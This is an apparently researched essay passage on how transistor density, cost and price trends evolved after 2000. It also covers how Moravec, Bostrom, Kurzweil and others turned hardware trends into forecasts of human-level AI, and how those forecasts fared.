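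Design costs rose too. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced system chip cost under 30 million dollars at the 90-nanometre node in 2004 and 270 million at the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes in 2014. The later figure adds 270 dollars to each chip for a company that sells a million of them, but only 2.70 dollars for one that sells 100 million. Makers of phone processors could therefore keep moving to new nodes long after companies with smaller markets could no longer afford to.

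Intel began selling 14-nanometre chips in 2014, the year iSuppli had expected further shrinking to become uneconomical. The cost argument did apply to individual companies. GlobalFoundries, whose New York factory Feldman had used as an example, gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018. That left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel developing the most advanced nodes.

### Density since 2014

From the mid-1990s until 2014, a new node arrived about every two years. Intel's 14-nanometre chips were already some months late because too many of them were defective. Intel had planned the 10-nanometre node for 2016, but Flamm reported in November 2017 that the company expected no 10-nanometre products before late 2018, and they reached buyers in volume only in 2019. Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), so it had to pattern the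 finest layers in many rounds. TSMC advanced in smaller steps and overtook Intel.

According to figures Flamm took from Intel, the average area per transistor fell five- to sixfold from 2008 to 2014, so density doubled about every 2.4 years. The next table continues the record with the gains TSMC has announced. "Logic" means circuits that calculate. TSMC defines a "mixed chip" as half logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analogue circuits.

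| Step | Volume production | Gain in density | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 2018 to 2020 | 1.8 times (logic) | 2.4 years |
| 5 nm to N3E | 2020 to late 2023 | 1.6 times (logic) | 5 years |
| 5 nm to N3E | 2020 to late 2023 | 1.3 times (mixed chip) | 9 years |
| N3E to N2 | late 2023 to late 2025 | at least 1.15 times (mixed chip) | up to 10 years |

These are a manufacturer's claims about its own products, and real designs vary. Independent estimates point to a similar conclusion. Soft Machines estimated the smallest possible transistor area at each node by multiplying the distance between gates by the distance between wires. Density on this measure doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and a little more slowly until 2009. Fin transistors then kept the trend going for about another decade, but it has clearly flattened since 2020.

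Much of the gap between logic and mixed chips in the table comes from SRAM, the memory used for caches, which stores each bit in its own cell. Intel's smallest cell shrank from 0.346 square micrometres at its 45-nanometre node to 0.05 at 14 nanometres, a sevenfold reduction in seven years. TSMC's shrank from 0.027 at 7 nanometres to 0.021 at 5, but was still 0.021 at the N3E node after another three and a half years of development.

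Logic could still shrink because designers could build its transistors with fewer fins, while each transistor in the densest SRAM cell already had only one. Memory cells are also unusually sensitive to small differences between transistors, which can make a cell lose its bit, and those differences matter more as transistors get smaller. If half a chip is logic that becomes 1.6 times as dense and the other half does not shrink, the gain for the whole chip is

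1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.5) = 1.23

which is close to TSMC's figure of 1.3. A processor with a large cache gains less still. With N2, SRAM began to shrink again. TSMC reported a record of about 38 million bits per square millimetre, although that is a modest improvement for two generations of work.

Designers can also put the memory on a separate piece of silicon and bond it to the processor. Koch and Patel identified AMD's X3D processors as the only major product that did so in early 2025. The next change to the transistor itself will probably be to stack the two complementary types that make up a logic gate instead of placing them side by side. Soft Machines, citing the 2023 edition of the roadmap that succeeded the ITRS, gives a date of around 2031 for this change and says it will essentially double density. Koch and Patel put the gain at about 1.5 times. After that, the roadmap projects no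 further shrinking, only more layers of circuits.

### The forecasts graded

Forecasts from inside the industry were mostly more optimistic than iSuppli's. In March 2002, Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reported that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected density to keep growing exponentially for at least another decade. Moore was more cautious. In an interview with Engineer Live around the fortieth anniversary of his law in April 2005, he said he could see two or three more generations ahead and thought a fundamental limit was 10 to 20 years away. At two years each, those generations would take only four to six years, so he evidently expected progress beyond what engineers could already see. CDRinfo's *Moore Muses on End of His Own Law* (2007) quoted a slightly narrower range from a talk that September, "another decade, a decade and a half". Fortt (2007), reporting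 on the same talk in *Live*, described Moore as amazed that the industry kept getting around its limits.

People often say that Gelsinger forecast in 2008 that Moore's law would last until 2029. The October 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Moore's law* attributes that date to Intel. Gelsinger's recorded remarks from the time are less definite. He gave no end date in *Pat Gelsinger Keynote*, the transcript of a speech in China that year. SYS-CON Media (2008) quoted him as seeing "no end in sight" and comparing Moore's law to driving on a foggy night, since for thirty years about ten years ahead had been visible. In CRN's *Intel's Gelsinger Sees Clear Path To 10nm Chips*, he saw a clear way to get below 10 nanometres but was unsure what came after. His colleague Craig Barrett predicted that the law would last another 15 years, according to HotHardware's *IDF Day 1* (2008).

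The industry roadmap projected an earlier slowdown. Google's *Moore's Law, Part 1* (2013) reports that under the 2010 update, transistor counts and densities would double only every three years after 2013. Allan's slides show that the 2009 edition already projected a three-year cycle after 2013.

| Forecast | Claim | Quantity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 2002 | At least another decade of exponential growth | Density | Correct |
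| Moore, 2005 | Fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years | Transistor size | Transistors were still shrinking after 20 years, but much more slowly |
| Moore, 2007 | Fundamental obstacle in 10 to 15 years | Pace of Moore's law | About right for density, which slowed around 2020 |
| Gelsinger, 2008 | Clear path below 10 nm, about ten years ahead | Process nodes | Correct for TSMC in 2018, too early for Intel |
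| Intel, 2008, according to Wikipedia | Trend continues through 2029 | Shrinking with good economics | Not yet due, but density is already far behind |
| Barrett, 2008 | Another 15 years | Moore's law | Held for counts on the largest chips until 2022, but not for density after 2020 |
| iSuppli, 2009 | No economic case below 18–20 nm from 2014 | Cost of volume production | Wrong: Intel sold 14 nm chips in 2014 |
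| Roadmap, 2009 and 2010 | Doubling every three years after 2013 | Count and density | Too slow for counts on the largest chips; close for density until 2020, then too fast |

Wiring gives a more precise check of the roadmap's forecast. The roadmap scheduled a half-pitch of 19 nanometres for 2016 and 13 for 2019. TSMC's finest wires reached a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres in 2018 and 14 in 2020, so the planners were one or two years early over a decade. Their clock speed forecasts from the same period were much less accurate, probably because engineers in 2009 had several candidate methods for printing finer lines but no way to lower the voltage of a conventional transistor without more leakage.

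Gelsinger later accepted the slower pace. He said transistor counts were doubling in close to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. The roadmap had given the same estimate more than a decade earlier.

Pessimists repeatedly predicted that transistors would stop shrinking sooner than they did. Fortune mentions experts who expected the end in 2010, with 28-nanometre chips, and others who expected it in 2020, with 5-nanometre ones. Even Bill Holt, who ran manufacturing technology at Intel, suggested in 2016 that the company would need something new within four or five years, possibly transistors that work by tunnelling. Intel still makes its transistors from silicon. These forecasters could see the obstacles but didn't foresee how engineers would overcome them. Optimists could list fixes for the next ten years, but those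 lists didn't show whether shrinking would continue after that.

### What a transistor costs

Intel published its version of Flamm's identity in 2015, with the 130-nanometre node set to 1. Flamm read the values off the company's chart.

| Node | Year in Flamm's table | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
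| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

From 2008 to 2014 the cost per transistor fell by two thirds, or about 17 percent a year. It would have fallen by 29 percent a year if processing costs had stayed constant and transistor area had halved every two years. In the last step from one node to the next, processing became 29 percent more expensive, the largest such increase since 130 nanometres, but area shrank so much that each transistor still cost 39 percent less.

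These figures come from a presentation to investors. Flamm found it suspicious that area per transistor falls by exactly 38 percent at each of five successive nodes, which looks more like a fitted trend than measurements. The figures also probably leave out research and development.

Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which bought their chips from contract manufacturers, all complained publicly that their costs had stopped falling as before. Some customers said that transistors had become more expensive at the 20-nanometre node. Nvidia and AMD skipped that node for graphics chips and stayed at 28 nanometres for five years. A Samsung marketing director said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres and would keep rising. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, disagreed. In PC Gamer's *Intel CEO Brian Krzanich says Moore's Law is alive and well*, he called Moore's law fundamentally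 a law of economics that gives twice the transistors for the same cost.

Part of the disagreement comes from which costs each side counted. Flamm points out that charts showing a rise in cost per transistor probably include the customer's design costs and masks, while manufacturers' charts cover only processing. Intel could spread its fixed costs over hundreds of millions of similar processors, so its transistors may well have become cheaper while a smaller customer's became more expensive. But even the decline in Intel's costs depended on frequent new nodes. If the 10-nanometre node had brought another 39 percent reduction, the five-year wait for it would have slowed the annual decline from 22 percent to about 9.

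Manufacturers do not publish comparable figures for the latest nodes. TSMC announced that N2 would have 1.15 times the density of N3E, so a transistor gets cheaper only if a finished wafer costs less than 15 percent more. Trade reports put the increase well above 15 percent. These reports are unofficial, and large customers negotiate their own prices, but nothing suggests a return to the cost declines of the 2000s.

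### The dispute over processor prices

Economists have tried to settle the question using price data. The official US index of processor prices fell by almost 50 percent a year around 2000, but by only about 3 percent a year in the early 2010s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that most of this slowdown was measurement error.

The official index tracks the price of the same processor from month to month. That worked while Intel cut the price of an old model when a better one appeared, but in the mid-2000s Intel largely stopped doing so. If Intel sells a processor for $300, then introduces one that is twice as fast at the same price and leaves the old price alone, the index stays flat because no model has changed in price, even though $300 now buys twice the performance.

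Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how price depends on a processor's performance, which economists call a hedonic index. Until 2004 the two methods gave nearly the same result. From 2008 to 2013, their index fell 43 percent a year, while the official index fell 8 percent a year. At those rates, a given level of performance would cost 6 percent of its original price after five years on their estimate and 66 percent on the official one. Thompson's figure for performance per dollar, a rise of 8 percent a year over the same period, is close to the official index and is open to the same doubt.

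The criticism of the official index is convincing, but a price decline of 43 percent a year is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It implies that performance per dollar rose 75 percent a year, while Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved by only 17 to 25 percent a year on single programs between 2005 and 2016. The rest of the gain would have to come from lower prices for new models or from a performance measure that counts extra cores. Byrne and colleagues, quoted in Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, acknowledged another puzzle. If processors were getting so much cheaper, computers should have been too, but the official computer price index was falling slowly.

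Flamm looked for a slowdown in products that Intel's pricing could not affect. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main memory of computers, fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2 percent a year until 2016. This is evidence that the slowdown was real, although three companies sold most of the world's DRAM by then and may have competed less on price. Prices are an uncertain guide to manufacturing costs. Intel's cost per transistor fell about 17 percent a year, so cheaper transistors could explain only part of a 43 percent fall in processor prices, if that fall was real.

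### Count, density and cost

Transistor counts kept pace with Moore's law until at least 2022, partly because chips got larger. Nvidia's H100, from that year, has 80 billion transistors and nearly fills the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Its 2024 successor has 208 billion, more than the 160 billion that a two-year doubling would give, but they are split evenly across two pieces of silicon. The package therefore kept pace with Moore's law, but each chip fell short with 104 billion transistors.

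Transistor density took a little over two years to double until about 2020, although some had predicted that it would stop growing around 2010 or 2014. Since then it has grown so slowly that a mixed chip's density would take nine or ten years to double. Soft Machines concludes that Moore's law in its strictest sense has run its course, which is right for density, the quantity its data measure.

Intel's cost per transistor fell until at least 2014, although more slowly than in earlier decades. For many customers of contract manufacturers, the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012 and has probably risen at the newest nodes.

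## How hardware trends were turned into dates for human-level AI

Forecasters who dated human-level AI from hardware worked with computation per dollar rather than transistor counts. They estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, chose a budget, and calculated when that budget would buy as much:

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain's operations per second ÷ operations per second the budget buys at the start)

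If the budget buys 10^12 operations per second and the brain performs 10^16, computers have to improve 10,000-fold. That takes 13.3 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months each.

The calculation appealed to people who distrusted expert guesses, because a hardware trend at least had decades of measurements behind it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions and could not distinguish those of experts from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. They also found evidence that people tend to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. MIRI pointed out that experts get no feedback on such predictions, so they can't learn to improve them.

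### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been making such estimates since the 1970s. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the human nervous system and thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. Moore's law alone, with a doubling every two years, would have supplied a factor of 32 in that time.

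Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

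or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The factor of 100,000 is the least certain number in the calculation. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg compared neuron counts instead of volumes and found that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. This smaller multiplier lowers the requirement to between 10^12 and 10^13, though Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Sandberg's other estimate, which counted signals between small groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10^16. Moravec defended volume as the better measure because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one large one.

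Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain played chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have been just as hard to rule out.

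Moravec based his date on a $1,000 machine. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but thought their owners would have better uses for tens of millions of dollars than imitating one person. By his data, computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

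That date did not require the fastest growth in his data to continue. A robotics program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, which left 17.6 doublings to go. Those doublings would have taken until 2016 at 12 months each, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at 24 months.

### Bostrom's supercomputers

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated when the world's fastest supercomputer, rather than a home computer, would match the brain's computing power. He used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower estimate of that power. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17, but his dates fit the unrounded number.

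The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait another ten years for access to such machines.

Bostrom doubted that anyone could extrapolate Moore's law more than about 15 years ahead, so his upper dates lay beyond the range he trusted. He defined the law as a doubling of processor speed, but added in a note that speed and density might not always rise together. He proposed to redefine it as computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In August 2000 he justified this by explaining that supercomputers were gaining power from more processors instead of much faster ones, and that what mattered for AI was how much computing power a large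 budget could buy. His forecast could therefore still hold after clock speeds stopped rising four years later.

Bostrom reported in October 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing the lower estimate. The hardware was on schedule, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

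### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. Imitating a particular person might require simulating every connection between neurons, which he estimated would take 10^19 calculations per second. He based his dates on when 10^16 calculations per second would cost $1,000, the price Moravec had also used.

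Personal computers then performed somewhat over 10^9 calculations per second, and Kurzweil's chart showed them reaching 10^16 in 2025. He chose an earlier date of about 2020 because special-purpose chips could improve price-performance a thousandfold on repetitive work, and because at least 99 percent of the computing capacity on the internet sat idle. He expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware.

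Going from 10^9 to 10^16 in 20 years takes 23 doublings, or one every 10 months. Kurzweil found a slower pace when he compared the computer he used as a student in 1967 with his 2004 notebook. MIPS per dollar had doubled every 18.5 months, and at that rate the 23 doublings would have taken until about 2041. He argued that this comparison left out gains in memory and software, and that growth was speeding up. By his count, price-performance had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005.

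Part of that pace came from increases in clock speed, which had already stalled. Kurzweil calculated that the price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years, but that the price of a transistor *cycle*, which includes clock speed, halved every 1.1 years. A ten-million-fold gain takes 26 years at the faster rate and 37 at the slower one. He did notice that Intel was moving to several processors per chip, and welcomed this as a way to limit heat. He pointed out that the brain also consists of a huge number of slow units working in parallel.

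Ray Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, depends even more on accelerating growth in computing power per dollar. In a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That requires 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months.

### One technology after another

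Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law would end, and expected it to do so before 2020. He argued that computing would keep growing because another technology would take over, an idea he had put forward in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and a levelling off that gives engineers a strong reason to develop a replacement.

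Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in his sequence, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he described how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, then switched to transistors, which work on a different principle. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

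Evidence from before the chip era supports part of this argument. Kurzweil plotted 49 computing machines from across the twentieth century, and Moravec plotted about 150. By Moravec's figures, computing per dollar grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two. Most of this growth happened before integrated circuits were common, so Moore's law can't have caused it, and it continued after vacuum tubes became obsolete.

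However, four changes of technology are a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* attempts as

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

For four successes in four cases, the rule of succession gives 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but molecular computing did not closely resemble them. It existed only in laboratories in 2005, whereas manufacturers were already selling transistors while vacuum tubes were still in wide use. The charts also can't show how long a gap between two technologies might last. A ten-year pause would be hard to see on a chart of a century but would invalidate a forecast for 2020.

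The acceleration of growth in computing performance is less certain than the growth itself. In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus compiled his own history of computing performance and found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. If growth sped up once, when electronics arrived, there is less reason to expect doubling times to keep getting shorter.

Moravec found a similar pattern within the chip industry. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres wide, engineers published many warnings that progress was about to end. Their colleagues in research laboratories had already found most of the solutions, which companies paid to develop when they needed them. The hafnium insulators and fin transistors that came later fit this account, but the supply voltage problem doesn't, because no laboratory had a replacement for the conventional transistor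 ready.

Processors are still silicon integrated circuits in 2026, so the sixth technology has not arrived in the form or at the time Kurzweil expected. He could answer that parallel and specialised silicon chips have kept computing per dollar growing. But if any improvement counts as the next technology, no evidence could refute the argument, so the predicted rate of growth is a better test.

### Emulating a brain in software

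Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered matching the brain more literally, by scanning one in fine detail and running a software model that behaves like the original. Engineers would need to know how the brain's parts work and affect one another, but not how the whole produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this gave emulation a clearer goal than AI, where nobody could measure how much work remained.

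The required computation depends on how much detail the model has to include. The table shows some levels of detail and, for each, the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run the model in real time.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
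| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical substances within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Computing per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend (doubling every 13 months) and every 6.4 years on the ordinary-computer trend (doubling every 23 months). A billion-dollar project could therefore start 11 years earlier than a million-dollar one on the faster trend and 19 years earlier on the slower one.

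Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the brain's electrical activity captures enough detail. Their table supports this only under certain conditions. On the slower hardware trend, $1 million would not buy enough computing power until 2068, and $1 billion would not until 2049. Sandberg later used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to estimate a range of dates for the arrival of emulation.

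Even with cheap computing, brain emulation would still require scanning a brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust on mapping the connections of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. The imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain, with 10^11 neurons, has about 1,400 times as many. At the same price per neuron, the checking would cost $10 trillion to $30 trillion, so an emulation project would have to automate it first.

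### How the hardware dates turned out

The forecasts for supercomputers were accurate. Japan's K computer reached 10^16 FLOP/s on the standard test in 2011, and IBM's Summit reached 1.2 × 10^17 in 2018. Between the 1997 machine that Bostrom started with and Summit, performance doubled about every 15 months, in the middle of his range. It kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising because governments bought machines with far more processors.

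Private buyers gained less. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. It is much faster with less precise numbers, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Forecast year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | Slightly over half in 2025 |
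| Bostrom, lower estimate | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | Supercomputer | Early 2010s | 2011 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Short by a factor of about 180 in 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 10^18 | $1 million computer | 2019 or 2042 | Short by a factor of about 18 in 2025 |

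Instructions, calculations and FLOP are not identical units, so only large differences in the table mean much. Kurzweil's $1,000 forecast is the clear failure, and it relied on the shortest doubling time. None of the outcomes tests the brain estimates. When a supercomputer passed 10^14 in 2005, nobody had software that could give it human-level intelligence, so its speed did not show whether 10^14 was enough.

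### The Uncertain Future

The forecasting tool The Uncertain Future replaced single dates with probabilities. The Singularity Institute developed it mainly in the summer of 2008 and announced its release on 12 December 2009. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) described it as a way to help people think through possible timelines with structured probabilistic models. The developers objected on the tool's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, that most futurists tell one specific story, although people usually know only that some outcomes are more likely than others.

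Users estimating the year in which Moore's law would level off had to assume that nothing very disruptive, such as a major nuclear war or human-level AI, happened first. Without this assumption, the reasoning would have been circular, because users were extrapolating the hardware trend to predict advanced AI, which could itself change that trend. The institute offered four views as guidance, with its own reading of what each implied.

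| Guide | Subject of his remarks | The institute's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 2008 | Intel's outlook for Moore's law | Computing per dollar keeps doubling regularly through 2029 |
| Moore, 2005 | Transistors approaching the size of atoms | Growth meets fundamental limits around 2015 or 2025 |
| Tuomi, 2002 | Consumer demand for faster chips | Growth slowly flattens at a limit set by demand |
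| Kurzweil, 2001 | One computing technology replacing another | Costs keep falling exponentially for at least a century |

The four men were forecasting different quantities. Moore could be right about the limit that atoms set on transistor size and Kurzweil right about computing per dollar, because a manufacturer can make transistors cheaper or arrange them better without shrinking them. The institute treated all four forecasts as being about computing per dollar, which it said had doubled every 18 months since at least 1960. It also took Gelsinger's date of 2029 from news coverage, although his recorded remarks were vaguer.

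Users could load a ready-made probability distribution for every guide except Tuomi. The medians were about 9.0 for Moore, 11.7 for Gelsinger and 16.1 for Kurzweil, apparently on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten. On that scale, the difference between Moore and Gelsinger equals 13.6 years of doubling every 18 months, which fits the gap between 2015 and 2029. Computing per dollar would level off 13 million times higher under Kurzweil's view than under Moore's. Depending on the guide a user chose, human-level hardware could therefore arrive early in the century or never become affordable.

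The range within each guide was much narrower. The 5th and 95th percentiles for Gelsinger were only a factor of 100 apart, so a user who loaded a single guide excluded most of the disagreement among the experts. The tool was mostly a conceptual demonstration. A better one would have derived growth rates and their uncertainty more directly from historical data.

### How far the date moves

A desktop computer of 2008 performed very roughly 10^10 operations per second, so a forecaster who accepted Kurzweil's 10^16 needed a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings. If the budget also grows 10,000-fold, from $1,000 to $10 million, computing per dollar has to grow only 100-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings. The next table shows when each gain arrives at different rates.

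| Doubling time | Millionfold gain per dollar | With 10,000 times the budget | Delay if the brain needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2028 | 2015 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 2038 | 2018 | 5 years |
| 24 months | 2048 | 2021 | 6.6 years |
| 2.6 years (1.3 times a year) | 2061 | 2025–26 | 8.8 years |

The slowest rate delays the hardware by 33 years compared with the fastest if the budget is fixed, but by only 11 years with the larger budget. Even at the slowest rate, the hardware arrives sooner with the larger budget than it does at the fastest rate with a fixed one. Assuming a $1,000 machine therefore mattered more to a 2008 forecast than the assumed pace of Moore's law.

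Moravec had an economic reason for his $1,000 limit, but his paper also contains an argument against applying it to research. He expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside robots, and then copy the results into many robots. A company that can sell millions of copies can afford to spend far more than $1,000 on training. The limit applies to running the finished program, so human-level AI could exist for years before everyone could afford it.

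Uncertainty about the brain's computing power can shift the predicted date as much as uncertainty about hardware growth. Slowing growth from a doubling every 18 months to one every 24 months delays a millionfold gain by ten years. Raising the brain estimate 100-fold causes the same delay at the 18-month rate. At the 24-month rate, replacing Moravec's estimate of 10^14 with the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for electrical activity delays the date by 53 years.

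But if computing per dollar stops growing completely, there may be no date for human-level AI at all. For example, if it doubles every 18 months from 2008 and levels off in 2015, it grows only 25-fold. The budget would have to grow 40,000-fold to supply the rest of the millionfold gain.

### Hardware without software

Even if Moore's law continued to hold, forecasters needed a reason to believe that enough hardware would produce intelligence. Moravec based his on the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Research groups had multiplied and funding had shrunk, so the cost of their machines fell from millions of dollars to thousands. He attributed the poor results of those decades to this lack of growth in computing power. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and computers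 began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles.

The economist Robin Hanson saw a selection effect in this history. Moravec's examples of progress that followed processor speed were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there. They chose problems limited by knowledge instead, where a faster machine would not help until it had enough facts about the world. Hanson saw no reason to expect progress on those problems to follow hardware.

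Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If so, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and spending the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model of 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year. If the cost of computing halves every year, each researcher has 10^8 MIPS in year 20. If ten researchers share the whole computing budget, each reaches that level in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time. He thus conceded part of Hanson's point, since the date then depends on the amount of research as well as on hardware. Hanson added that if researchers could work equally well in any number, the best plan would be to stop AI research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

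Moravec's thesis adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the opposite view. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy considered existing computers sufficient and thought the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, hardware trends gave no information about when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec thought McCarthy and others had imitated only conscious reasoning, and that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and stored knowledge.

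Other critics disputed the idea that software would keep up with hardware. In *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that programs had become larger and slower as processors got faster. Larus's later measurements of Windows supported this claim for ordinary software. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, expected AI to succeed eventually, but in 2006 he denied that Kurzweil's exponential curves proved it would.

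In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil said the controversy was now about algorithms, and he expected researchers to find them by studying the brain with ever better scanners. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Progress in understanding would therefore slow, even if scanners and computers improved exponentially.

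Kurzweil replied that the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, limits how complex the brain's design can be. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example refutes the claim that software never improves quickly. But it is a single well-defined problem on which programmers could measure every improvement, which they could not do for general intelligence. The genome's size limits the length of the brain's specification, but even a short specification can be very hard to work out from the finished brain.

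Some experiments support the idea that the cortex has a simple design. Bostrom cited work on newborn ferrets in which the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features when it received signals from the eyes. If one piece of cortex can learn the job of another, researchers may need to discover only a few learning rules. In 1997 Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that they would know enough in about 15 years. He also thought that backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers later used it to train networks many orders of magnitude larger. The software required less neuroscience than he had assumed, which he could not have learned from hardware trends.

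In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon treated hardware as one influence among several. They wrote that an end to Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries or social collapse could delay AI, while better algorithms, larger datasets or progress in neuroscience could speed it up. Considering all these factors makes a precise date impossible, but it describes the problem better than a formula in which only hardware changes.

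In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, rejected using the brain to estimate how much computation AI would need. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. Better algorithms also reduce the computation AI requires, while the brain's requirement stays the same. He cited Moravec's forecasts as an early example of the mistake.

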